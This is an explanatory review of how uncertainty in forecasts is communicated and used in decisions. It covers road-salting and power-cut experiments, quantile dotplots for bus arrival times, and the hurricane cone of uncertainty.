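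Manski considers three defences of certitude. The first is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but he finds little evidence for this, since people vary greatly in how they deal with uncertainty. The second is that a shared figure helps people coordinate, as when both parties in Congress argue from the same budget estimate. The third is that it takes less effort to choose the best action for one assumed future than for many. That is true, and the heating company loses no money by planning for just one. But a road manager who assumed the low would be exactly 34 would never salt at that forecast, and would pay $1,988 for the two nights instead of $1,137. Manski also warns that policymakers who believe a prediction is accurate will see little reason to pay for better research or spread their risks. He concludes that certitude is useful in limited circumstances at most.

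Giving a probability only partly solves the problem, because the probability can also be falsely precise. The US National Cancer Institute's online tool estimates a woman's chance of developing breast cancer from eight facts about her and her family. Guidelines from 2017 recommended routine screening if the five-year probability was below 1.7% and preventive treatment if it was higher. Manski found that the tool gave only a single percentage, although the original research included confidence intervals, which were much wider for some women than for others. A woman whose result was 1.8% could not tell whether her true risk was almost certainly close to that or might easily be half as large.

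The cost-loss rule can handle uncertainty about p if someone can say how likely its different values are. The average loss is pL, so the average of those values is enough to apply the rule. Manski is concerned with cases where nobody can credibly give those likelihoods. If the evidence supports only a range for p, and C/L lies inside that range, the rule doesn't determine whether to act.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) extends this criticism to medical prediction. If researchers assume the wrong mathematical form for a patient's risk, the estimated probabilities may stay wrong however many patients they study. A confidence interval that reflects only the number of patients would narrow around the wrong value as that number grew. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes exact predictions as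 still routine in policy analysis and statements of uncertainty as rare.

### The road-salting experiments

The cost-loss rule shows how useful a probability is to someone who uses it correctly. *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, by Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, tested what people actually do with a probability by having participants play the manager of a road-maintenance company. Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington adapted the task, and Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) published the results in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives a full account of three experiments that appear to be the same as those in the 2012 paper.

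In the first experiment, 304 psychology students made decisions for 120 winter nights. Salt cost $1,000 a night in play money and a frost on unsalted roads brought a $6,000 penalty, so the threshold was again one in six. Anyone who salted every night would finish with $24,000, and participants received a real dollar for every $1,000 above that. After each decision they saw the actual temperature. All of them received a point forecast, and three of the four groups received something more:

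- One group also saw the probability of frost, such as "a 20% chance the temperature will be 32°F or less".
- Another saw the same information as a frequency: "20 out of 100 days like this".
- A third saw advice to salt or not to salt from a decision aid that applied the one-in-six rule, without being told the rule.

LeClerc also varied the size of the forecast errors. For half the nights, the average error was 3.3 degrees. For the other half, LeClerc kept the same point forecasts but doubled the standard deviations, which raised the average error to 6.5 degrees. The chance of frost ranged from 10% to 51% with the smaller errors and from 26% to 51% with the larger ones. The best policy with the larger errors was therefore to salt every night, but the point forecasts did not show this.

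LeClerc scored each choice by its average cost, regardless of the actual weather, to keep luck out of the scores. Salting always counted as $1,000, and not salting at a 40% chance of frost counted as $2,400. The table gives the results for participants who started with the smaller errors. The shortfall is how much more their choices cost per night than the best possible choices.

| Forecast | Shortfall, smaller errors | Shortfall, larger errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
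|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| With advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| With probability | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| With frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Over both halves of the experiment, the groups given a probability or a frequency made significantly better choices than the group given only a point forecast, and their choices suffered less from the larger errors. LeClerc also compared nights on which salting was the right choice at either size of error. When the errors doubled, people given a probability or frequency went from salting on 64% of these nights to 72%, while people given neither went from 63% to 58%. The forecast temperatures were the same as before, so the larger errors made frost more likely, but people given neither salted less.

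Participants did not use the cost-loss rule itself. When LeClerc asked about their strategies, only 2 of the 155 people given a probability or frequency mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those who reported a cut-off put it at roughly 30%, almost twice the correct figure. On nights with a 17% to 23% chance of frost, people who saw the probability left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those given only a point forecast. Caution would have had the opposite effect, leading people to salt at lower probabilities than the rule requires. LeClerc points to an established finding that people often gamble to avoid a certain loss.

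These mistakes cost little, which helps explain how the same people could do better overall. At a 20% chance of frost, not salting costs $1,200 on average, only $200 more than salting. At a 45% chance, it costs $2,700, or $1,700 more than salting. People given a probability or frequency salted on 77% of all nights above the threshold, compared with 70% for the other two groups. They also wasted less salt, salting on 16% of nights below the threshold, compared with 26% for the others.

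The benefit depended heavily on the order of the nights. Among the nearly half of participants who started with the larger errors, the kind of forecast made no significant difference, even after the forecasts improved. LeClerc also left two of the four months out of the main comparison because many participants had run out of play money by the last month. The claim that probabilities protect decisions against forecast errors therefore rests on results from participants who saw fairly accurate forecasts first.

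Errors also reduced trust. People who started with the larger errors rated their trust at 2.02 out of 5, and it rose only to 2.36 when the errors shrank. People who saw the smaller errors first rated their trust in those forecasts at 2.86. LeClerc concludes that participants could not regain lost trust, though they did regain some of it. Among people who started with the smaller errors, those shown a probability or frequency trusted the forecasts more, but when the errors doubled, the drop in their trust was not significantly smaller than other people's.

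The decision aid applied the correct rule every night, yet people who received its advice did little better than people with no help. They may not have known the rule behind the advice. But in the second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc explained the calculation to one group and the long-run benefit of following the advice to another, and neither explanation lowered the average cost of their choices. Another possible reason is false alarms, which LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) examined in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. When the aid recommends salt at a 25% chance of frost, three out of four such nights stay above freezing, and the advice looks wrong on each of those three.

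The third experiment, with 178 participants, combined advice with a probability or a frequency. Participants' choices cost an average of $1,034 a night with advice and a probability, $1,054 with advice and a frequency, and $1,121 in a comparison group given only a point forecast. LeClerc recommends the combination, partly because the advice should prompt people to salt when the chance of frost is low but above the threshold. The results don't support that reason, since people with both advice and a probability left the roads unsalted on 60% of those nights, compared with 55% in the comparison group. The experiment also had no group with a probability alone, so it can't show that the advice added anything.

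All the forecasts were written as sentences, so these experiments support giving people the probability but do not show which graphic works best. The participants were also students playing for a few dollars.

### Cutting the power before a windstorm

Fygenson and colleagues used charts for a decision with the same structure, whether to shut off a power line before the wind passes 50 mph. With the payoffs described earlier, cutting the power is better on average when the probability of the wind passing 50 mph is above 35%. If the wind stays below 50, someone who cuts the power loses 2 cents instead of earning 5, a difference of 7 cents. If the wind passes 50, cutting the power earns 3 cents instead of losing 10, a difference of 13 cents. The threshold is the probability p at which these differences balance, 13p = 7(1 − p).

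Readers can use a shaded band to make this comparison if its width suits the payoffs. In these experiments, a quarter of the possible winds lay above the upper edge of the 50% band, so cutting the power whenever the band crossed 50 mph meant using a threshold of 25% instead of 35%. This made no difference here because the researchers tested no probabilities between 25% and 50%. With a 95% band, the same rule would have meant a threshold of 2.5%.

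With a threshold of one in six, the road manager needs a band that leaves a sixth of the outcomes beyond each end, which is very nearly one standard deviation either side of the forecast. On the first night that band runs from 33 to 35°F, entirely above freezing, and on the second it runs from 30 to 38°F, which includes freezing. The band would lead to the right decision on both nights, but only for someone with that manager's costs.

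Participants did well with the 50% band. In the first experiment, someone who followed the cost-loss rule exactly would have earned about 93 cents on average over the 36 charts, and someone who cut the power every time would have earned about 3 cents. The median participant earned 88 cents. But every group saw the band, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done with a single line.

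The threshold also helps to judge the effect of the low-confidence captions, which made people cut the power more often at a 25% chance of crossing and less often at 50% and 75%. If low confidence means that the true standard deviation is twice the one on the chart, a 25% chance becomes about 37%, just above the threshold, and cutting the power becomes the right choice. Under the same assumption, a 50% chance stays at 50% and a 75% chance falls only to about 63%, so people should still have cut the power in both cases. They may have treated doubt about the forecast as a reason not to act, as LeClerc's participants did when they had only point forecasts.

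In the experiment, the outcomes followed the percentages on the charts, so ignoring the captions would have been the best strategy. But real forecasters presumably have reasons for their doubts, so a grid operator would be unwise to ignore those doubts.

How confidence was shown mattered in a few cases. Fygenson and colleagues found that transparent icons, and a dark blurred outline around the band, increased the effect of low confidence when the chance of crossing was smaller and reduced it when the chance was larger. People found the outline a less natural sign of uncertainty than a blurred icon and a more natural sign of danger, so some may have cut the power because the chart looked alarming. Red, yellow and green also suggested danger, but affected decisions much as text did.

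### When one map has to serve both purposes

The forecasts for the two frosty nights could also be for two counties on one map, both with a forecast low of 34°F. A value-suppressing palette would show the county with a standard deviation of 1°F in colour and the one with a standard deviation of 4°F in grey. A road manager scanning the map would probably pass over the grey county, the only one that needs salt.

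Uncertain estimates are a good reason to hold back when looking for a pattern. But when a forecast is on the safe side of a danger mark, the danger comes from the uncertainty, so more uncertainty can be a reason to act. Fading the county would also be a mistake if the forecast were 30°F. The wider spread would then reduce the chance of frost from 98% to 69%, which is still about four times the manager's threshold.

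A display modelled on a hypothesis test also ignores costs. By the usual standard of about two standard errors, a 2% chance of frost counts as close to no frost. But if an untreated road led to a hospital and a frost would cost $100,000, spending $1,000 on salt would be worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 1%. People therefore need to see smaller chances when an event would cost more.

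Mason and colleagues do not recommend suppression for such decisions, so the objection applies only when a single public map must serve both kinds of reader. The objection is also weaker for pixel maps than for palettes that turn grey. On a pixel map, about 31% of the cells in the uncertain county would be below freezing, compared with about 2% of those in the other county. If the colours changed sharply at 32°F, the manager could still find the county that needed salt. The hidden-digit experiment did not test whether people can judge these proportions well enough to act on them.

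A map of the probability of frost would help the manager more, but it would not be enough for everyone. Suppose a fruit grower's blossom dies at 28°F, and protecting it costs 5% of the crop's value. The forecast for one place has a mean of 34°F and a standard deviation of 4°F, and the forecast for another has a mean of 33°F and a standard deviation of 2°F. Both give a 31% chance of frost (a temperature below 32°F), so the map would show both places in the same colour. The chance of a temperature below 28°F is about 7% in the first place and 0.6% in the second. The grower should protect the blossom only in the first place, but could not tell this from the map. *The Advantage of Numeric Uncertainty Information For Decision-Making With Two Thresholds* examines decisions with more than one threshold, and suggests that numbers can help with these decisions too.

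A probability can serve people with different costs, as long as they care about the same event. A road manager who salts at 17% can use a forecast of 31%, and so can a more cautious neighbour who salts at 5%. Advice to salt assumes one person's costs, and LeClerc suspects that participants disregarded it partly because their own tolerance for risk differed. Such differences are likely to matter outside the laboratory too. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar power-cut task, in which experienced grid operators accepted much less risk than members of the public.

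A forecaster who doesn't know who will use the map could show the whole distribution, which readers can use whatever their danger mark and costs. But they would have to work out the probability for their own danger mark before comparing it with their threshold, and hardly any of LeClerc's participants attempted that comparison even when given the probability.

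## Bus arrival times: which display leads to better choices

The road manager needed only one probability, the chance of frost, to decide whether to salt. Someone catching a bus has to choose when to get to the stop, and the chance of missing the bus depends on the time they choose. But many transit apps give only a point forecast, such as "10 minutes".

### The quantile rule

Suppose a woman is meeting her grandson off a bus that is due in 10 minutes. Each minute she waits at the stop costs her a, and each minute he waits there for her costs b. Let F(t) be the probability that the bus has come by time t. If she puts off her arrival by one more minute, she saves a if the bus has not come yet and loses b if it has. The average saving is a(1 − F(t)) and the average loss is bF(t). Delaying is worthwhile while the saving is larger, so she should arrive when the two are equal:

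a(1 − F(t)) = bF(t), which gives F(t) = a/(a + b).

She should therefore be at the stop when the chance that the bus has already gone is a/(a + b). This is called the quantile rule because a quantile is the value that an outcome falls below with a given probability. The cost-loss rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, whereas this rule uses a ratio of costs to pick a point in the predictive distribution.

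If a is 1 and b is 9, the ratio is 1/10. In a bell curve, 10% of outcomes lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 minutes, she should arrive in 10 − 1.28 × 2, or about 7.4 minutes. With a standard deviation of 4 minutes, she should arrive in about 4.9 minutes. If she took the point forecast literally and arrived in 10 minutes, her average penalty would be 8 instead of 3.5 with the smaller standard deviation, and 16 instead of 7 with the larger one.

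She can find these times on a quantile dotplot without arithmetic. On a chart with 20 dots, two dots represent a 10% chance, so she counts two dots from the left and arrives before the third. If the designer places the dots at the 2.5th, 7.5th, 12.5th percentiles and so on, the second and third dots are at 7.1 and 7.7 minutes when the standard deviation is 2, and at 4.2 and 5.4 minutes when it is 4.

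A passenger's losses are different, because missing the bus by one minute is as bad as missing it by five. Suppose that missing it is as bad as spending 60 minutes at the stop, half for the wait until the next bus and half for being late. Arriving a minute later saves one minute at the stop but loses the equivalent of 60 if the bus comes in that minute, so the passenger should arrive once the chance of its coming in the next minute reaches about 1 in 60. With a standard deviation of 2 minutes, that means arriving at 5.5 minutes, with about a 1% chance of having missed the bus. With a standard deviation of 4, it means arriving at 2.4 minutes, with about a 3% chance, so no single quantile suits every forecast. Both chances are below the 5% that each dot represents on a 20-dot chart, so a passenger might do better with 50 dots worth 2% each.

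### Reading a probability off the screen

Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) introduced the quantile dotplot in *When (ish) is My Bus?* to show uncertainty in predicted bus arrival times. They first surveyed 172 users of OneBusAway, an app that predicts bus arrivals. One of the most common uses of the app was deciding when to start walking to the stop. Users also wanted to know how likely a prediction was to change unexpectedly.

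The researchers needed a chart small enough for about ten buses to fit on a phone screen. They put the point forecast on the distribution itself because placing it at the right-hand edge let people ignore the distribution. They plotted evenly spaced quantiles as dots because these always give the same picture for the same forecast, while random draws could look very different each time.

The researchers tested four displays on 541 people, most of whom already used the app: a density plot, quantile dotplots with 20 and 100 dots, and a row of 50 thin stripes, packed more closely where arrival was more likely. In one scenario, someone wanted to get coffee before the bus came, and participants estimated the chance that the bus would arrive within 10 minutes. On average, participants slightly overestimated the probabilities, by similar amounts with every display.

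The displays differed more in how consistent people's answers were. When the true probability was 50%, the standard deviation of the answers was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with 100 dots or the density plot, and 16 with the stripes. The researchers attribute the greater consistency with 20 dots to people's ability to recognise groups of up to about five objects without counting them. With 100 dots, people probably stopped counting and judged the area, as they would on a density plot.

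The 20-dot display did better than the density plot by only 1 to 3 percentage points, and participants found the density plot more attractive, rating it 66 out of 100 against 43 for the dots. Most of those who commented on using the displays while walking to a stop doubted that they could use any of them.

### Choosing when to leave

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested whether such displays improve choices as well as estimates. Their analysis covered 408 people recruited online, who each made up to 40 decisions with one type of display. In one scenario, participants were watching television at home before meeting friends for brunch. They earned 8 coins for every minute at home and 14 for every minute at brunch, and lost 14 for every minute at the stop. The researchers based these values on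 a survey of ten regular bus riders. Anyone who missed the bus had to wait for a later one, so the choice resembled the passenger's problem above. After each decision, participants saw when the bus came and how many coins they had won or lost. The coins determined a cash bonus.

The displays included these:

- An unhedged display showed only the most probable arrival time.
- Three text displays gave the time after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving.
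- An interval plot marked the middle 50% and 95% of the distribution.
- Density plots came with and without a marked 50% interval.
- Quantile dotplots had 20 or 50 dots.
- A cumulative curve showed, for each time, the probability that the bus had still to come.

The cumulative curve is the most direct display for the quantile rule, because the woman meeting her grandson only has to find where it falls to 90%. In their 2018 review, Hullman and colleagues recommended that experiments include a display without uncertainty and a text version for comparison, and the bus experiment had both.

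Like LeClerc, the researchers scored each choice by its average result, then divided that by what the best choice would earn. By the last decision, people who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the maximum, 5 percentage points more than people who saw the display without uncertainty (95% interval 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with about 7 for the other group. People who saw the cumulative curve did nearly as well, although earlier researchers had thought it too difficult for the public.

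Among the text displays, the 60% and 99% versions led to decisions nearly as good as those made with the 20-dot chart, but people with the 85% version learned little and did about as badly as those who saw no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues point out that a sentence gives only one point in the distribution, and the right point depends on how bad it is for a person to wait or to miss the bus. They suggest people may also have read 85% as nearly certain. They see no reason to expect the 60% or 99% version to beat the 85% version in general.

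### What a perfect user would have gained

A score of 97% sounds impressive, but its meaning depends on what someone could earn without looking at the display. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, proposed a method for working this out. They imagine a perfectly rational participant who knows how the experiment generates its forecasts, and calculate two scores:

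- The baseline is what this participant would earn without seeing any display.
- The benchmark is what the same participant would earn by using the display perfectly.

The difference between the two is the most the display can be worth in that experiment. The worked example is another salting decision, in which the forecast low is always 5°C but the standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally often. Salting on a night without frost loses 10 points, and not salting on a night with frost loses 100. Without a display, the best policy is never to salt, which loses an average of 7.96 points a night. Someone who sees the standard deviation can salt only when it is 4 or 5 degrees, which reduces the average loss to 5.69. The display is therefore worth at most 2.27 points a night. A display of the point forecast alone is worth nothing, because it always shows 5°C.

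Real participants usually score below the benchmark, and Wu and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. Suppose people in the bus experiment arrive later when the forecast is later, but always three minutes too early. Adding three minutes to every answer would then produce good choices. The researchers make a similar correction by replacing each answer with the best choice for the situations in which people gave it. The shortfall this removes is optimisation loss, which arises because people had the information but did not use it well. Any remaining shortfall is belief loss, caused by people not telling different forecasts apart.

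When they applied this method to the bus experiment, they found that someone who ignored the display and always chose the same good arrival time could earn 92%, 90% or 96% of the maximum, depending on the scenario. Using the display perfectly would have added only 4 to 10 points, which makes a score of 97% less impressive and a gain of 5 points look larger. Participants had little financial reason to try, because perfect use would have added only about 4 to 28 cents to their pay for the whole session.

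The display that showed only a point forecast also held more information than it seemed to. Each forecast in the experiment had a different average arrival time, so a perfect participant could have worked out the entire distribution from the point forecast. Real participants could hardly be expected to do this, but the experiment therefore compared how easily people could use the displays more than how much information they held. In real life, two buses can both be due in 10 minutes and have very different spreads, so leaving out the spread could worsen people's choices more than it did in the experiment.

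Most of the losses came from people using the information badly. The displays conveyed at least 61% of the available information in one scenario and at least 80% in another. In the third, they conveyed over 65%, except for the unhedged display, which conveyed 47%. People who saw intervals had the most trouble using the display to choose well, and people who saw the cumulative curve had the least.

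The ranking of the displays is less certain. Wu and colleagues averaged over all the decisions, whereas Fernandes and colleagues had ranked performance on the last one. In the new analysis, the 60% text display came first in two scenarios, and the 85% version, which had done so badly before, came first in the other. The 50-dot chart came fourth, fourth and eighth. Practice might explain part of the difference between the two rankings, if text is easier to use at first and dots work better once people have learned to use them. But in the original analysis, people using the 50-dot chart were already ahead at the start.

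Wu and colleagues also could not reproduce the original payoffs exactly. Their figures were within 100 coins of the originals, but using the display perfectly was worth only 69 to 93 coins per decision, so a difference that large could easily change how the displays rank. The experiment is better evidence that showing the uncertainty can help than that 50 dots are the best way to show it.

Such rankings may also depend on whether people have been taught to read the displays. Sarma, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Tasks and Telephones*, argue that participants often misunderstand the task or choose a poor strategy, and that researchers then blame the display. They say that testing people on an unfamiliar chart without teaching them to read it is like giving calculus questions to someone who knows only arithmetic. They also suspect that one display may suit beginners and another experienced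 readers. A transit app has both kinds of user, and the display that works best for new users may not remain the best as they gain experience.

### Animated outcomes

A passenger who can take either of two buses has to compare two distributions of arrival times. Suppose one bus is due in 10 minutes and the other in 12, each with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the errors are unrelated. The 10-minute bus has about a 76% chance of arriving first, but separate charts of the two distributions do not show this probability, and few people could calculate it.

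With a hypothetical outcome plot, readers can count how often the first bus arrives before the second. Each frame of the animation shows one possible arrival time for each bus, drawn from the two distributions. The first bus might come after 9 minutes and the second after 13 in one frame, and after 12 and 11 in the next. The first bus will be ahead in about three frames out of four.

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, compared these animations with error bars and with violin plots, which show a distribution as a shape that is widest at the most likely values. People made much more accurate judgements with the animations when a plot showed two or three quantities. For most questions about a single quantity, they were about equally accurate with all three displays. The animations so far seem more promising for choosing between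 buses than for deciding when to be at the stop for a particular bus.

Animation takes time to read, because after eight frames a viewer can estimate a probability only to the nearest eighth. People often check a transit app in a hurry, so Kay and colleagues chose a static display.

Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to trends in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*. As Kale (2022) describes the task in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Reasoning with Uncertainty Visualizations*, participants saw a chart of data beside two reference displays, one of a growing trend and one of no growth, each with its random variation. They chose the trend more likely to have produced the data. People made this judgement better with animations than with error bars or static charts that overlaid many possible lines. In Hullman's model, described earlier,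 viewers judge a pattern by imagining other data that the same process could have produced. The animation showed viewers those data, so they did not have to guess how much the data would vary.

### Judging by the distance between averages

People may ignore variation even when a display shows it. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) asked 622 people to play a fantasy sports game. Each chart showed two distributions of a team's predicted score, one with a new player and one without. Participants estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the new player. They then decided whether to pay $1 million in play money for the player, for a chance to win an award worth $3.17 million. The team had a 50% chance of the award without the player, so the player was worth buying if that chance rose by more than about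 32 percentage points (1/3.17), to about 82%.

All the charts had the same scale, but some showed narrow distributions and others wide ones. When the team would score more with the new player 72 times out of 100, the average scores with and without the player were about 3 points apart on the narrow charts and 9 points apart on the wide ones. Anyone who looked only at the distance between the averages would think the player was three times as valuable on the wide chart.

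Of the 442 participants who gave usable descriptions of their methods, most said they judged by distance. The table compares the four displays, and its errors are for the versions without an added line at each average.

| Display | Average error in estimates (percentage points) | Mentioned distance but not spread | Judged distance relative to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals | 14.8 | 65% | 10% |
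| Animated outcomes | 14.0 | 64% | 7% |
| Density plots | 12.4 | 62% | 10% |
| Quantile dotplots | 8.6 | 58% | 5% |

With every display, people underestimated the difference the player would make. Those who saw animations could easily have made the estimate by counting the frames in which the team did better with the player, but only 19 of the 121 who described their methods did so. Quantile dotplots led to the best estimates, even though few people took the spread into account. Many people who saw the dotplots judged how much of the distribution lay beyond the score needed for the award, often by counting dots.

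Participants relied on distance in the same way when deciding whether to buy. On narrow charts without the added lines, the average participant began to buy at close to the right chance of winning. On wide charts, where the averages were further apart, they began to buy when the chance was still 9.5 percentage points too low. Adding lines at the averages increased this bias by about 2 points. Density plots without the lines seemed to support the best decisions overall, although a different display produced the most accurate estimates.

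Kale and colleagues suggested that people may use different shortcuts for the two tasks, and noted that participants were paid only for their decisions. Wu and colleagues also reanalysed these data, and found that participants had taken much more information from the charts than their estimates implied. A participant who ignored the charts could earn an average of $1.57 million per decision, and one who used them perfectly could earn $1.77 million. Participants' actual decisions earned close to the higher figure, though not all of it. Decisions based on their stated estimates would have earned less, but correcting those estimates for consistent errors recovered much of the difference.

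People therefore seem to have had trouble turning what they had learned into the number the researchers asked for, which was how often the team would do better with the player than without. But their winnings depended on whether the team passed a fixed score. Asking directly about the chance of winning would have been a fairer test of whether people understood the charts.

### From one bus to a whole forecast

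*Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* notes that experiments that pay people for good decisions have become more common since the bus study. However, a display that works for a single quantity may not work for a whole forecast. *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (2025) says that quantile dotplots and animated outcomes help people reason about the probability of a single quantity, but that designers have fewer options for showing a whole field of data with its uncertainty. One row of dots is enough for a bus, but a temperature map has no room for 20 dots at every town. An animation can show a complete possible map in each frame, but the viewer then has to remember how towns compared from one frame to the next.

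## The hurricane forecast cone

A hurricane forecast shows where the centre of a storm is expected to be at several times over the next five days, and the uncertainty grows with each one. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) shows this uncertainty on a map as a pale region that starts at the storm and widens along its expected path. Most people call this region the cone of uncertainty. The NHC introduced it in 2002, and it now gets more attention than almost any other hurricane graphic. As Hurricane Irma approached Miami in 2017, the cone accounted for more than 70% of page views on the NHC's website, according to *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season* (Henson, 2026).

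### How the NHC builds the cone

The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Forecasters predict where the storm's centre will be 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead.
2. For each of these lead times, the NHC takes its official forecasts from the past five years and measures how far the centre turned out to be from its predicted position.
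3. It finds the distance that contains two-thirds of those errors and uses it as the radius of a circle around the new predicted position.
4. It encloses the whole area that the circles sweep out along the track. The circles themselves do not appear on the map.

The 2026 cones are based on forecast errors from 2021 to 2025. The table gives three of the Atlantic radii, with a calculation of what they imply for a place exactly on the predicted track.

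| Hours ahead | Radius of the circle | Chance that the centre is within 30 nautical miles of its predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39 nautical miles (45 miles) | 48% |
| 72 | 95 nautical miles (109 miles) | 10% |
| 120 | 200 nautical miles (230 miles) | 2% |

The percentages assume that the errors follow a bell curve equally wide in every direction, so the chance of an error larger than r is (1/3)^((r/R)²), where R is the radius of the circle. A place in the middle of the cone's wide end is therefore much less likely to have the storm overhead at the predicted hour than a place in the middle of its narrow end.

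The radii are the same for every storm in an ocean basin during a season. Two hurricanes' cones are equally wide at each lead time, even if computer models predict similar tracks for one storm and widely different tracks for the other. The cone can be calibrated over many storms, but it does not narrow when a particular storm is easy to predict.

Each circle is designed so that the storm's centre will be outside it about a third of the time. Henson describes this as straying outside the cone one time in three, a common shorthand that is not quite equivalent. The National Hurricane Center explains that checking whether a storm's whole path stays inside the cone ignores most timing errors. A storm that moves in the predicted direction but too slowly may be well outside the 72-hour circle after 72 hours and still be inside the cone.

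The cone also covers only the storm's centre, not its size, rain or storm surge (seawater that the wind pushes ashore). A storm can do damage far from its centre, so a town outside the cone may flood even if the forecast is perfect. The cone narrows as the NHC's forecasts improve, and most of the Atlantic radii for 2026 are 4–8% smaller than in 2025. More of the damage is likely to fall outside a narrower cone, because hurricanes themselves have not become smaller to match.

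### Hurricane Charley and the thin black line

Until 2009 the standard version of the map had a black line down the middle of the cone, marking the predicted track. The line is a point forecast, and in August 2004 many people in Florida seem to have paid more attention to it than to the cone.

Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, reconstructed what people saw as Hurricane Charley approached. From early on Thursday 12 August until late the next morning, the forecast track line ran through Tampa Bay. At 2 pm on Friday it moved about 100 miles south to Charlotte County. Charley came ashore there less than two hours later with winds of 145 mph, and many residents had not left. The director of the National Hurricane Center pointed out that the area had been in the cone for four days and under a hurricane warning for 24 hours.

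Federal agencies later surveyed residents about their decisions. In the zones most exposed to flooding, 53% of people around Tampa Bay had evacuated, compared with 31% on the southwest coast, which includes Charlotte County. About half of the southwest residents who stayed said they would have left if Charley had seemed to be heading directly for them. These answers are consistent with people relying on the line, but residents gave them after the storm, and Broad and colleagues do not claim that the graphic caused anyone to stay. Official evacuation notices, housing and past experience also affect such decisions.

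The researchers also collected 101 articles about the cone from Florida newspapers. Of these, 42% included advice not to focus on the line, and 13% included an argument for removing it. The weather service then asked the public to choose between three designs, and 540 of the 962 people who responded preferred the original. Another 201 chose a set of coloured circles, and 121 chose a version that kept the dots for the predicted positions without the line between them. One respondent complained of mentally joining the dots, which defeated the purpose of removing the line. The respondents were volunteers who already followed hurricane forecasts, so the vote is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

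In 2009 the NHC removed the line from the default map on its website, though viewers can still switch it on.

### Taking uncertainty for something definite

Some people mistake the edge of the cone for the limit of where the storm can go. Henson cites a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians in which nearly half thought that the cone showed every possible track. Others mistake the cone's width for the width of the storm, or the whole cone for the area that the storm will damage. According to the *Final Literature Review Summary Report*, a government assessment of Hurricane Matthew in 2016 found that many of the weather service's own partners saw the cone as a zone of impact.

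Mistaking the cone for the storm is a deterministic misreading, like mistaking the ends of a temperature interval for the day's high and low. The best evidence about such misreadings comes from that earlier temperature example. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) gave people forecasts of the daytime high and night-time low, each with an 80% prediction interval. Some participants saw the interval drawn as a bracket with the point forecast in the middle. If the forecast high was 41°F and the bracket ran from 36 to 46, someone who misread it would expect a high of 46.

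In their later account, Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, report that 36% of participants made this mistake. The researchers tried to fix the graphic in several ways:

- They drew the bracket with broken lines, or replaced it with a bar whose ends were blurred and transparent.
- They turned the bracket around so that people would probably read the point forecast first.
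- They put the key to the numbers inside the forecast, where they thought people could not ignore it.
- They added a separate line joining the day's high and low, so that people would see that the bracket must mean something else.
- They removed the ends of the interval and printed only the point forecast with a plus-or-minus figure.

People kept making the mistake even with the last design, in which reaching the wrong answer required arithmetic. When a sentence replaced the graphic, 94% of people identified the high and low correctly.

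Joslyn and Savelli suggest that people prefer a definite reading because it requires them to think about only one outcome. The preference is stronger when a graphic looks like something familiar, such as the day's high and low, which weather websites often show together. In one study they describe, a third of professional forecasters took deeper colours on a map of the probability of rain to mean more rain. People can misread text too. Most of the Germans who saw a 30% chance of rain thought it meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

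Despite the misreadings, people who had an interval made better decisions about freeze warnings than people who had only a point forecast. They did equally well whether the interval was shown as a bracket or a sentence. They also expected a narrower range of temperatures than people who saw no interval, who overestimated the uncertainty.

### Experiments with cones and sampled tracks

The cone is easy to read as a definite area because outlines on a map usually mark real areas. One alternative is an ensemble display, or spaghetti plot, which shows a sample of possible tracks as thin lines that spread apart as the forecast gets less certain.

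In *Understanding the Cone of Uncertainty* (2015), Ruginski and colleagues asked participants to estimate how much damage a hurricane would do at a given location, using one of five displays: a cone with a central line, a cone without one, a cone shaded by probability, a single track, or a set of sampled tracks. According to a later summary by three of the researchers, *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017), people who saw any of the three cones expected more damage at a place in the middle of the forecast if the storm would reach it later, while those who saw sampled tracks expected less. Expecting less damage makes more sense, because the storm is less likely to pass close to any one place further ahead, and nothing on the maps indicated that it would grow.

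Damage could reflect either a storm's size or its strength, so Padilla and colleagues tested the two separately. They showed 179 students at the University of Utah forecasts for two real hurricanes, as either a cone or a set of sampled tracks. A red dot marked an oil rig at one of 12 places, on both sides of the forecast's central line and at six distances from it. Participants had to assume that the storm would hit the rig. One group chose the storm's size on arrival from nine circles, and another chose its wind speed from nine gauges. Neither display gave any information about changes in size or strength, so the right answer was always the starting value.

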